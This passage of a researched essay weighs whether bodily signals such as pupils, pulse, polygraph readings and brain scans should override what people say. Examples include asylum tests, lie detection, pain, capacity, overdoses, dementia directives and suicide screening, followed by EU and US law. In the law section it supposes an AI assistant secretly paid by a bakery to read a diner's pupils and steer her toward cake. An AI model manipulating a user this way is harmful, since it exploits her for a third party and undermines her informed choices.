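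In a second case, the authorities made the same mistake with a psychological test instead of a bodily one. In 2015 a Nigerian man known as F applied for asylum in Hungary. Officials found no contradictions in his account but rejected him because a psychologist's personality tests had not confirmed that he was gay. According to the summary of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-473/16, F* (2018), a Hungarian forensic institute approved the methods, and the Hungarian court then considered itself bound by the psychologist's report.

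The EU court ruled that authorities may not treat an expert report as binding or base their decision on it alone. It also barred this kind of psychological test as a disproportionate intrusion into private life. According to its press release, *An asylum seeker may not be subjected to a psychological test* (2018), the report's reliability was "at best, only limited", and F, the asylum seeker, could not consent freely because his future depended too heavily on the outcome.

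The court also noted that officials don't always need to establish whether an applicant is gay. A man whose neighbours wrongly believe he is gay may be in as much danger as one who is, so even a perfect test of his orientation wouldn't show whether he is at risk.

### The polygraph

The polygraph records heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and sweat while an examiner asks questions. It measures reactions to a perceived threat. A former US Defense Department examiner told NPR that a reaction doesn't necessarily mean the person is lying (*The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers*, 2025).

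The best-known official assessment of the polygraph is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which a committee of scientists wrote for the US government. It drew on 57 studies, and in nearly all of them examiners asked about a specific incident, such as a staged theft. In those conditions the polygraph separated lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". The committee thought these rates probably overstated the polygraph's accuracy in practice, because volunteers in a laboratory have little to lose. It expected lower accuracy when agencies screen employees with vague questions about whether they have ever revealed a secret.

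Another problem with screening is that spies are rare. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than the committee believed the polygraph to be. The agency can choose how strong a reaction counts as failing.

| Setting | Employees who fail | Spies among them | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 1,606 | 8 | 2 |
| Lenient | 41 | 2 | 8 |

At the suspicious setting, only one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. For at least half of them to be spies, the number of loyal employees who wrongly fail would have to drop from 1,598 to no more than 8 out of 9,990. That means reducing the test's false-alarm rate from 16 per cent to 0.08 per cent.

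The errors may also affect some people more than others. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people can react as liars are expected to when they belong to a stigmatised group or when others already believe they are guilty. Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whose fear the prosecutor took for guilt, would have belonged to both groups.

The committee said that if agencies must screen people with a polygraph, a failed test should lead only to an investigation, never to a sanction. This resembles the view that a signal should only prompt a question. But while a diner's answer can settle what she wants for lunch, an employee who fails a polygraph has already answered, and asking her again won't help an agency that doubts her word.

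Brian O'Neill spent 27 years at the CIA and oversaw the vetting of staff. He writes in the Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* that agencies have halted security clearances over strong reactions to polygraph questions about drugs or foreign contacts, even when nobody ever documented a disqualifying act. Polygraphs can also miss deception. The Daily Beast's *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* recalls that Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying for the Soviet Union.

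Agencies keep using the polygraph partly because people confess during the test. But the National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily with a working polygraph than with a broken one they believe works. If they don't, the useful evidence comes from what people say under pressure, and the readings may add nothing.

The tests remain common in American government, although federal law bars most private employers from using them. In August 2026, investigators tested about 50 members of the Pentagon's Joint Staff to find the source of press leaks.

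### Automated lie detectors

Between 2016 and 2019 the European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a research project in which an animated border guard questioned travellers through a webcam while software looked for signs of deception in tiny facial movements. In an early trial with about 30 people, the software was right roughly three-quarters of the time. When the journalist Ludovica Jona tried it at the Serbian-Hungarian border for The Intercept in 2019, it classed four of her 16 honest answers as false. The project ended that year without producing a system in regular use. The EU's AI Act treats such tools as high-risk but doesn't ban them outright.

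The Pentagon's plans are less clear. Defense News' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget includes $31 million for a new polygraph project, covering scoring algorithms and thermal cameras that detect changes in blood flow. In July 2026 an official praised AI analysis as "standardized, objective" and said the models were trained mainly on data from volunteers in laboratories. After Defense News asked about scientists' criticisms, the agency responsible said its current work included no analysis of faces or voices, but it didn't address the models researchers had been building to detect deceptive language.

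Training lie-detection software on volunteers repeats the weakness that the National Research Council found in older polygraph studies. A student lying about a staged theft doesn't feel the fear that an officer with a career at stake may feel even when telling the truth. If the software mistakes that fear for lying, it will do so consistently, because it scores everyone by the same rule.

### Why pain medicine kept the patient's word

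Doctors have strong reasons to want an objective test for pain, because patients sometimes exaggerate to obtain drugs or compensation, and some can't describe their pain at all. Yet when the International Association for the Study of Pain, the main professional body in the field, revised its definition of pain in 2020, it still said in a note that doctors should respect a person's report of pain. It defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience that is associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that is, so someone can be in pain without any damage that a scan could detect.

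In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues identified a pattern of brain activity that distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth in healthy volunteers more than 90 per cent of the time. But brief pain from a hot probe on the arm is very different from years of back pain. In 2017 a task force of the association, led by Karen Davis, concluded that brain imaging wasn't good enough to support or dispute an individual's claim to be in chronic pain. It rejected the use of scans as a lie detector for pain, but encouraged research that might lead to better treatment.

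Newer work is more impressive, but it still depends on people's own reports of pain. In 2023 Prasad Shirvalkar and colleagues reported on four people with severe chronic pain who had electrodes implanted in their brains. For months, the patients rated their pain several times a day while recording their brain activity, and the researchers could then predict the ratings from the recordings. In 2025 Nahian Chowdhury and colleagues used two brain measures to predict which of 150 volunteers would report more pain after an injection in the jaw. Both studies treated the ratings as correct, so neither could show that anyone had misreported their pain.

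Doctors often disbelieve patients about their pain, and critics say the American practice of treating pain scores as a "fifth vital sign" encouraged doctors to overprescribe opioids. But a doctor can believe a patient who rates her pain nine out of ten and still refuse to prescribe an opioid, so he doesn't need a machine that contradicts her to justify the refusal.

### Would better accuracy have helped?

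Better accuracy would have helped most with the polygraph. If a test found all ten spies and accused nobody else, much of the case against screening would disappear. But agencies would need to know they had such a test, and the National Research Council found that they didn't collect data in a form that could show how accurate their screening was. Similarly, the Czech officials would probably never have found out if they had wrongly rejected a gay man and sent him home. Pain researchers can at least compare each reading with what the patient reports.

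Even when a test is accurate, the interests of whoever uses it can affect the results. The agency in the committee's example could fail 1,606 people or 41 with the same equipment, depending on whether it worried more about missing spies or losing staff. An asylum office under pressure to reject people faces a similar temptation when it decides how strong a response must be to count. Doctors have interests too, but they usually want their patients to feel better. An insurer that wanted to scan claimants' brains would be in much the same position as the asylum office.

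A more accurate test may be even harder for people to challenge. The Hungarian court deferred to a weak report because experts had approved its methods, and it would have had more reason to defer to a strong one. F could answer questions about his life, but he could hardly argue with an interpretation of his personality that he could not check. An applicant needs to see the evidence, challenge it with other evidence, and present both to someone who is free to reject the test.

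In Canada, greater accuracy would simply have done more harm, because the government was looking for people it had no good reason to exclude.

### From the interview room to lunch

All of these failures come from settings where people had little choice about being tested. Courts, historians and scientists examined these cases because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often such readings fail. A diner who buys her own glasses can take them off, and she isn't trying to prove an asylum claim. Wanting cake is also far more common than spying, so false alarms needn't outnumber correct readings as they do in security screening.

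Her assistant can still have some of the same weaknesses if it never checks its guesses with her or if its maker profits from selling cake. The comparison becomes much closer if her employer supplies the glasses and receives the readings, because she could then lose her job for taking them off.

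## When a person's words may lose their authority

Even firm defenders of the authority of stated preferences accept that some people's statements can't settle a matter. Groll gives Bob the final say over his feeding tube but lets somebody else decide for Carl, who is too confused to weigh the risks. Bodily signals can matter a great deal in cases like Carl's. But the reason for setting his words aside is his confusion, and a pulse reading alone could not provide that reason.

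### When there are no words

Some people with profound intellectual disabilities never use language, so those who look after them go by their faces, sounds and movements. Suppose a man in a care home stiffens whenever he hears the bath running. His carers can't ask him why, but they can fill the bath before he comes in, or try a shower, and see whether he relaxes. This doesn't override a stated preference, because he hasn't stated one, and if they ignored his reaction he would have no influence over his own bath. Carers also have to learn each resident's signs, since one may hum when he is content and another when he is in pain.

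A severe brain injury can leave someone awake but apparently unaware. As many as 15 per cent of patients diagnosed as unaware are in fact conscious, according to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* (Graham, 2020). In the best-known case, researchers put a woman in a brain scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis or moving around her home. The same brain areas became active as in healthy people, and the activity stopped when the researchers told her to stop. A few patients have since answered yes-or-no questions using such methods.

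These answers are voluntary, even though it takes a scanner to detect them. The woman imagined tennis because someone asked her to, so her response was closer to speech. Graham gives an example of an involuntary signal. Two months after a car hits Frieda, a 32-year-old cyclist, a recording of her brain's electrical activity shows a response to her own name. That response suggests she may recover, but it doesn't show whether she wants doctors to keep her alive.

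Somebody else has to decide for Frieda. The usual rule is to follow her written instructions if she left any, then to work out what she would have chosen, and to consider her best interests only if both fail. Graham thinks this is the wrong order for patients who may be aware without appearing to be. Only 25 to 30 per cent of people have written instructions, and few have thought about being conscious but unable to move. Frieda's values may also have changed since the accident. Graham would have her family base the decision on how she is likely to be experiencing her condition now, which makes any sign of comfort or distress very important. But Graham admits that very little is known about that experience.

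### Who is able to decide

Most patients whose decisions are in doubt can speak. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can make a decision until someone shows that she can't. She lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it, or communicate a choice. An unwise decision alone doesn't show that she lacks capacity. American emergency doctors apply a similar test. According to ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency doctors, it includes the ability to understand the alternatives to a treatment, including no treatment.

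A person has or lacks capacity for a particular decision at a particular time. A woman with dementia may be able to choose her lunch but not to decide whether to sell her house.

An involuntary signal can help show whether someone has the capacity to make a decision. Suppose a diabetic man is rambling and waves an ambulance crew away, and a finger-prick test shows that his blood sugar is dangerously low. The reading is a good reason to doubt that he can weigh the decision, but it isn't evidence that he secretly wants to go to hospital. He may still refuse once the crew have given him sugar and his head has cleared. Patrick (2025), in *According to Which Criteria Should a Return EMS Trip of Long Duration*, complains that ambulance crews often learn to check only whether a patient is alert and oriented before accepting a refusal. Patrick wants them to examine the patient thoroughly and take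 a full set of vital signs.

Questioning a patient's capacity to decide is sensible, provided medical staff don't look for doubts only when they dislike the answer. Few doctors test the capacity of a patient who agrees with them. If a hospital measured pulse and pupils only after refusals, it would find reasons to question some refusals but no consents.

### Refusing help after an overdose

Naloxone can wake someone from an opioid overdose within minutes, but it can wear off before the opioid does, so doctors usually advise observation in hospital. *Non-transport after prehospital naloxone administration* found that patients refused the trip to hospital in 42 per cent of 1,600 overdoses that one urban ambulance service treated in 2018. Those who refused had further overdoses that needed an ambulance at a rate 66 per cent higher than those who went. Refusing may not have caused the difference,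 since people who refuse may already be at greater risk. *Impact of Bystander Naloxone on Emergency Medical Transport Refusal After Opioid Overdose* found that refusals rose in Connecticut between 2019 and 2024.

*Revive and Refuse* (Marshall, Derse and colleagues, 2023) argues that some patients who refuse care after being revived from an opioid overdose aren't choosing autonomously, even though they seem to have capacity. They may still be intoxicated or in sudden withdrawal. Marshall and colleagues add that long-term addiction changes how people judge risks and makes them favour immediate rewards over larger later ones. Many people with addictions say afterwards that such choices weren't really their own.

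Critics reply that leaving can be rational. Patients may expect contempt from staff, or fear the police or losing custody of a child, and most people revived with naloxone don't relapse into an overdose when it wears off. *Shades of grey* describes a deeper disagreement about addiction itself. Louis Charland holds that people addicted to heroin can't competently consent to a prescription for it, because compulsion has changed the values they reason with. Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu think addictive desires are ordinary desires for pleasure, only stronger, and that they leave people fully autonomous.

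The argument of Marshall and colleagues is hard to confine to a few cases. In *From Opioid Overdose to LVAD Refusals*, Smith, Smolenski and colleagues (2024) apply it to heart-failure patients who turn down an implanted pump. One man had a 60 per cent chance of surviving a year without the pump. He remembered the figure but remarked that a truck could also hit him while he changed a tyre. Another patient said that having tubes coming out of the body "is not me". Smith and colleagues see signs of impaired autonomy in these responses, such as a failure to foresee how well people adapt. They may be right, but nearly everyone reasons like this about something, and if people lost their authority over such lapses, hardly anyone would keep it. Smith and colleagues also warn against extrapolating too far, since a closer examination might show that some of these patients lacked capacity after all.

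The practical advice in *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting* is easier to apply. If a patient regains capacity, even briefly, the crew must respect a refusal. If the patient loses capacity again while the crew is still there, the crew may assume consent and resume treatment. Breathing rate and blood oxygen are very useful here because they can show that the opioid is taking hold again. If the readings stay normal and the patient understands the risk, the crew can offer to wait nearby or leave more naloxone with a friend.

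### Margo's earlier self

Someone who wakes from an overdose can soon speak for herself again, but someone with dementia may never regain the capacity she had when she gave her instructions. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) describes Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order, and was among the happiest people he had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks us to suppose that Margo, while well, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now has an illness doctors could easily cure.

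Dworkin would follow Margo's directive and let her die. He thinks we respect people's choices because choosing lets them live by their own sense of what matters. If we did so because people know their own interests best, he says, we would have to explain why we defer to smokers. Margo can no longer shape her life in this way, so her directive is the last choice of this kind she made. He also doesn't accept that her happiness makes treatment kinder. Her happiness satisfies what he calls her experiential interests, which are in things she enjoys for how they feel. But her critical interests, which are in what would make her life as a whole a success, are still those she had when she signed the directive.

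The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that many people take each day as it comes and adjust, rather than trying to give their lives a coherent story. People who sign directives may also be badly mistaken about what dementia would be like, and Margo can't revise her directive after finding out. Dresser thinks letting Margo die would plainly harm a contented woman for the sake of interests she no longer cares about.

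Agnieszka Jaworska takes a middle position, according to Carter. She argues that people with quite advanced dementia can still value things as well as enjoy them. When people value something, they think they are right to, and their self-respect is tied to it. Margo's smile as she paints wouldn't show whether she values painting or only enjoys it, but shame at a picture that had gone wrong would suggest that she values it.

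Carter points out that Dworkin could dismiss Margo's present values as not genuinely hers, much as people wouldn't want to be held to opinions they expressed while on a hallucinogenic drug. But Carter rejects Dworkin's assumption that a genuine value has to fit the story of a whole life. At eighteen, Carter sang in a band and was certain that life would be incomplete without a chance at a musical career, but later dropped the idea. Carter would ask what Margo authentically prefers, counting her settled dispositions now as well as her past decisions, and would overrule her directive when the treatment is painless and would save her life.

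How much Margo's happiness should count surely depends on why she signed the directive. If she expected to be frightened and miserable, her happiness shows she was wrong about what worried her, and following the directive would defeat its purpose. If she didn't want her grandchildren to remember her this way, she may have foreseen that she would be happy and refused treatment anyway. Nobody can learn her reason from her face, so people who write directives would do well to include their reasons.

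An English court faced a similar conflict in 2011. A brain infection had left a woman known as M minimally conscious, and her family asked to stop feeding her artificially because she had often said that she wouldn't want to live like that. Her carers testified that she tapped her wrist in time to fast music and relaxed when they massaged her hands, though certain songs made her weep. The judge gave her past remarks little weight and refused the request, partly because she had some good experiences and could have more. He also said that a valid written directive refusing such treatment would have settled the matter, despite the carers' evidence.

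### A reaction-time test for suicide risk

Doctors have reason to look past a patient's words when she may be about to kill herself. Nock, Park and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring the Suicidal Mind*, cite a study in which 78 per cent of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts the last time they spoke about them. People may deny such thoughts to stay out of hospital. But the figure doesn't show that denials are usually false, because it leaves out everyone who denied such thoughts and lived.

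Nock and colleagues gave 157 patients in a psychiatric emergency department an implicit association test that measured how quickly they paired words such as "me" with words about death or life. Among the 91 who had attempted suicide at some point, 14 tried again within six months. Of the 22 whose results showed a stronger association with death than with life, 7 made another attempt (32 per cent), compared with 7 of the other 69 (10 per cent). The patients' own predictions helped identify who would try again, though the test improved on them, while clinicians' predictions did not help.

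That striking result came from a small sample, and later research has been less encouraging. In *The death-implicit association test and suicide attempts*, Sohn, McMorris and colleagues (2021) combined six studies that followed 781 people in total. They found that the odds of an attempt within six months were about three times as high for those the test flagged, but they advise doctors not to base decisions on the test alone. In *Implicit cognition tests for the prediction of suicide risk of non-suicidal self-injury*, Ji, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine studies of young people and concluded that such tests work for up to about three months but give inconsistent results by six.

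In the largest direct comparison with self-report, asking adolescents questions predicted suicide attempts better than a reaction-time test did. Brent, Grupp-Phelan and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of self-reported risk and protective factors and the death implicit association test*, followed 1,679 adolescents from 13 emergency departments, 85 of whom attempted suicide within three months. If one adolescent who made an attempt were paired at random with one who didn't, their answers to a few questions would rank the first as being at higher risk 87 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the reaction-time test and 50 per cent for a coin toss. Adding the test to the answers made no real difference.

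The questions covered topics such as past suicidal thoughts, connection to school and recent bad events. They worked even better, at 91 per cent, for adolescents who had arrived without reporting suicidal thoughts. A teenager who hides current suicidal thoughts may still answer truthfully about these other topics.

The other difficulty is false alarms. In the study by Nock and colleagues, the test identified half of the patients who later attempted suicide and wrongly flagged 19.5 per cent of the rest. The table applies those rates to 1,000 patients.

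| Patients who will attempt suicide | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Share of flagged patients who will make an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (about the rate among Nock's 91) | 75 | 166 | 75 | 31% |
| 50 (about the rate in Brent's sample) | 25 | 185 | 25 | 12% |
| 10 | 5 | 193 | 5 | 2.5% |

Brent and colleagues deliberately recruited more adolescents at high risk, so an ordinary emergency department would probably fall below the middle row. If it detained everyone the test flagged, it would hold at least seven people for each one who would have made an attempt, and still send home half of those in danger. Patients would also soon learn to avoid the department.

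The danger of death can justify stopping someone for a while, especially when they may not have made a settled choice, as with the young man in van Oosterum's example. But the test doesn't directly measure either the danger or whether the choice is settled. A quick association between "me" and "dead" is a reason for a longer conversation. Psychiatric Times' *Suicide Risk Assessment in Patients Denying Suicidal Intent* (2026) describes another approach, in which doctors look for an acute "suicide crisis syndrome" whatever the patient says about her intentions. Hawton, Lascelles and Pitman (2022) want doctors to spend less effort on prediction and more on understanding each patient's situation and making a safety plan with her. Their approach needs the patient's cooperation, which she is more likely to give if she thinks the doctor believes her.

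### Drivers who say they are fine

A tired driver risks other people's lives as well as his own, which makes his preferences much less important. Since July 2024, every new car in the European Union has needed a system that warns drowsy drivers, often by detecting changes in how they steer. The standard for these systems still comes from what people say about themselves. The rules use a nine-point scale on which people rate their own sleepiness, and the car must warn the driver by level 8, when staying awake takes some effort.

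In 2021 the US Congress ordered the road-safety regulator to require technology in new cars that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. The regulator missed its November 2024 deadline for a final rule.

A car that refused to start for a drunk man would override his choice because of a signal, but nobody would need to claim that he really wanted to walk. He may sincerely want to drive home. The justification depends on whether he is likely to hit somebody, so the manufacturer has to show that the signal predicts bad driving. Marie, the surgeon Prégent describes, could fairly demand the same kind of proof from her hospital.

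The car also has to be very accurate before it does more than warn. If it wrongly refused one trip in 1,000, someone who made four trips a day would be stranded about three times every two years. Usually she would only be late for work, but one of those trips might be to escape a wildfire, so a car that can refuse to start needs an emergency override. A mistaken warning does far less harm, so the law can require warnings based on much cruder sensors.

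The argument from danger to others doesn't apply to a driver's other preferences. If the same camera detected him gazing at a burger restaurant, nobody's safety would depend on whether he stopped there.

### Permission given in advance

An alcohol interlock keeps a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Courts often order drunk drivers to install one, but a man who doesn't trust himself after a few drinks could also choose to. If he later says he is fine to drive but the device detects alcohol, the car won't start. The test overrides what he says because he asked for that when he was sober.

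The classic case is Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens and to ignore him if he begged to be released. People who make such arrangements use their authority to control their own future, as they do when they sign a lease. Those who defend stated preferences should find this exception easier to accept than the others, because the signal has only the authority that the person's earlier words gave it. If no one were allowed to bind himself, a recovering alcoholic also could not arrange for others to refuse him a drink on his worst evening.

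The objection is that the man who has been drinking on Friday also has a will, and it isn't obvious why his decision on Tuesday should govern him. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a large estate. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to revoke it. She may feel bound by her promise to the young man, but the older man hasn't been drinking and has changed his mind, which people are entitled to do.

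An ignition interlock, which stops a car from starting when the driver has been drinking, is easier to defend because the driver will be sober by morning and can say whether he still wants it. It also responds to something known to impair judgement, and it leaves him free to take a taxi. Pupils and pulse are much less suitable triggers. Suppose a diner who eats when she is stressed tells her assistant in January to refuse any order for cake while her pulse is raised. On her birthday in March, she orders cake with her pulse racing. A raised pulse doesn't show whether she is having a lapse, celebrating or has changed her mind. It would be fairer for the assistant to make her wait ten minutes and then accept her answer, and to let her cancel the arrangement whenever she is calm.

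Some permissions given in advance shouldn't be binding. A woman might tell her partner on Monday to ignore her if she says no on Friday but seems aroused. If she does say no on Friday, she has withdrawn her consent, and he must stop. The interlock only keeps a man from doing something, but this arrangement would let someone else do something to her body while she objected.

Someone who clicks "accept" to get her new glasses working hasn't bound herself as Ulysses did, even if the terms of service include a line such as "you agree that we may act on your biometric responses". Companies may be tempted to treat that line as advance permission. But Ulysses knew what the Sirens' song would do to him, chose to be tied up, and had a crew with nothing to gain from keeping him tied.

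## What the law says about reading and acting on these signals

Terms of service can't give a company more power to act on a customer's biometric responses than the law allows. The main laws that apply to the diner's glasses cover inferring emotions, manipulating people and handling personal data, but they don't address what should happen when her pupils suggest a different preference from the one she states. The European Union has some of the most detailed rules in all three areas.

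### May a system infer what someone feels?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban responds to the imbalance of power in those settings. The ban has no exception for workers who agree to the use of such systems, as shown by the clause reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*.

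The hospital that monitored Marie, the surgeon, would presumably rely on the safety exception to the ban in the European Union's *AI Act*. A recital to the Act limits that exception to systems sold "strictly for medical or safety reasons", such as therapy. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidance on the ban, general monitoring of stress at work doesn't count as a safety measure. The hospital might therefore not qualify for the exception, even with evidence that distressed surgeons harm patients.

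The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, but the ban mentions only emotions, so the Future of Privacy Forum thinks it may not cover intentions. An employer could then argue that it is legal to use software that predicts from a worker's pulse whether she plans to resign, even though software that detects whether she is unhappy is banned.

Outside work and education, the Act generally classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which means companies may offer it if they meet certain requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) class a smart watch that infers mood from voice and heart rate as high-risk, even if only the wearer sees the result. A camera that detects a drowsy driver is not high-risk, because the Commission regards fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion.

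Some high-risk systems are exempt from the requirements if they are shown to pose little risk, but not if they profile people. Profiling includes predicting someone's interests or likely behaviour, so an assistant that infers a diner's intentions from her pupils would be hard to exempt.

The requirements include testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition. Products already on sale by then will have to comply only if their makers significantly change the design or if public authorities use them.

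Since 2 August 2026, companies that use emotion recognition on people have had to tell them. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, they must do so by the time a person first encounters the system, for instance with a pop-up before a game starts. The diner would therefore learn that her glasses infer her feelings, but the company wouldn't have to tell her each time it acted on an inference.

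### May it use what it infers to influence her?

The AI Act also bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads someone to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company can break the rule without intending to, because the ban covers a system's effects as well as its objectives. According to Taylor Wessing's *Prohibited AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), the ban exempts common and lawful business practices.

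If a bakery secretly pays the assistant to read the diner's pupils and steer her towards cake, the arrangement may well count as manipulative, but one slice of cake would hardly count as significant harm. However, the Act recognises harm that builds up over time, so a regulator might have a case if the assistant did this every day to someone with diabetes.

Proving that the assistant changed her decision would be harder. As in the experiments on gaze and timing, the effect might show up only across many people, so a regulator would need the company's records. The 2026 amendments help when the same company builds both the AI model and the assistant that runs on it, because the EU's AI Office can then generally order the company to give it access to the assistant and explain how it works.

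The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the list of banned practices to address non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material, according to its recitals. It left the bans on emotion inference and manipulation unchanged.

Colarocco objects in *Europe's AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed* that the manipulation ban targets a technology instead of a harm. A company can tune an endless feed to keep people scrolling with ordinary A/B tests, without anything that legally counts as AI. That is true of the AI Act, but the EU's older law on unfair commercial practices applies whatever technology a seller uses, and it doesn't require significant harm. A practice can be illegal if it uses deception or undue influence that is likely to make an average consumer buy something she otherwise wouldn't. For the bakery's cake, this law is probably more useful than the AI Act.

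### Which signals the data laws cover

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. This includes the diner's gaze, pulse, muscle activity and pupil size, as well as a note that she probably wants cake. A company needs a legal basis, such as her consent, to use this data, and may use it only for purposes compatible with its original purpose for collecting it.

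The GDPR gives stronger protection to "special categories" of data, such as health data, but biometric data count as one only when a company uses them to identify someone. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, the AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, to include eye tracking and heartbeats whatever their purpose. So a pupil reading can be biometric data under the AI Act without getting the GDPR's stronger protection.

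The EU's top court ruled in 2022 that information belongs to the special categories if it indirectly reveals something sensitive, such as sexual orientation. Colarocco therefore goes too far in arguing that psychological profiles inferred from behaviour fall entirely outside them. A record of Alfred's arousal at dinner would probably qualify, but a record that the diner craves cake probably wouldn't unless the company used it to infer something about her health.

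Even brain recordings don't always qualify for the GDPR's stronger protection. Spain's data protection authority and the EU's privacy supervisor concluded that they often do, according to El Derecho's *El reto para la protección de datos que supone el tratamiento*. In Britain, which has its own version of the GDPR, the regulator convened 20 members of the public to discuss brain data. Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar* reports that they were surprised to learn that such data don't automatically qualify.

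American states have gone further on brain data but left out most other signals. Colorado and California passed laws in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. Future of Privacy Forum's *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* explains that the first four define neural data differently from one another. The table compares the states' special rules for neural data with the GDPR, a federal bill and Chile's constitution.

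| Law | Brain activity | Activity of other nerves | Eyes, heart and muscles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado | If used to identify someone | If used to identify someone | Unclear |
| California | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Connecticut | Yes | No | No |
| Montana | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
| MIND Act (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they can reveal mental states |
| Chile | Yes | No | No |

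Montana's law excludes the "downstream physical effects" of nerve activity and names pupil dilation as an example. The law is otherwise one of the strictest. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) notes that companies often need separate consent for each purpose and each outside company that receives the data. The diner would get this protection if her glasses measured her brain waves, but not if they were used to infer the same thing from her pupils. Other state privacy laws may still cover her pupil data as ordinary personal information.

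The MIND Act, which three US senators introduced in 2025, covers more signals but would mainly tell the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to study how to regulate them. According to Captain Compliance's *Emerging U.S. Regulation of Neural Data*, the bill was still in committee in January 2026. Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* adds that the FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but that this protects people less than the state laws do.

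Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and the information from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the brain data its headset had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment. The court was protecting his control over the recordings, and nobody had used them to contradict him.

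UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. Curtis, who runs UNESCO's New Delhi office, describes it in *Safeguarding human agency in the age of neurotechnology* as technology-neutral and says it affirms mental privacy and "cognitive liberty". Curtis mostly discusses brain signals, but a technology-neutral standard makes little sense if a company can avoid it by reading signals with a camera instead.

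The Open Knowledge Foundation's *8 recommendations to shape the future of our brain commons* (2026) proposes a simpler test based on whether a company intends to infer mental states, whatever data it uses. This is close to Magee and colleagues' category of cognitive biometric data, and it would remove the odd difference in how Montana treats brain waves and pupil measurements. But regulators would have to establish the company's intent, and a company could say it measures pupils to adjust screen brightness.

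### Can she contest what a system concludes about her?

The GDPR gives people the right to correct inaccurate data about themselves, including conclusions a company has drawn. If the diner's profile lists her as "vegetarian" because she often orders salad, she can have it changed. A score of "60 per cent likely to want cake" is harder to correct. The EU's data protection authorities give the example of software that puts a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease. The classification isn't necessarily wrong if he never develops the disease, because it only stated a probability. The diner can ask to add a statement that she doesn't want cake, but the company needn't give it more weight than its score.

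Hungary recognised a transgender man as a refugee but registered him as female, and it refused to correct the entry without proof of surgery. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Hungary had to correct inaccurate data about his gender identity. Officials could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, but they couldn't demand proof of surgery. As in its rulings on asylum seekers, the court limited the evidence officials could require but didn't say they had to accept his word.

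The GDPR also limits decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human review, give her side and contest the decision. The court has ruled that she is also entitled to an explanation she can understand of how the system used her data.

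The rights to human review and to contest an automated decision would help a woman whose insurer refused her claim because software detected stress in her voice. The insurer couldn't necessarily avoid these rules by having an employee approve the software's result, because in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. But the person who reviews her case may still believe the software and uphold the refusal.

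It would rarely help with lunch, because moving cake up the menu probably doesn't affect her significantly, even if the assistant does it every day for years. These rights could also change, since Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process.

### What the ethics advisers recommended

In September 2026 the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, published a statement on combining AI with devices that read the brain. The statement, Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, argues that protecting each person's data isn't enough. It also addresses the whole infrastructure of devices, models and business practices, because such systems could infer hidden mental states and shape people's thinking through continuous feedback. The group acknowledges that many of these abilities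 are still unevenly developed.

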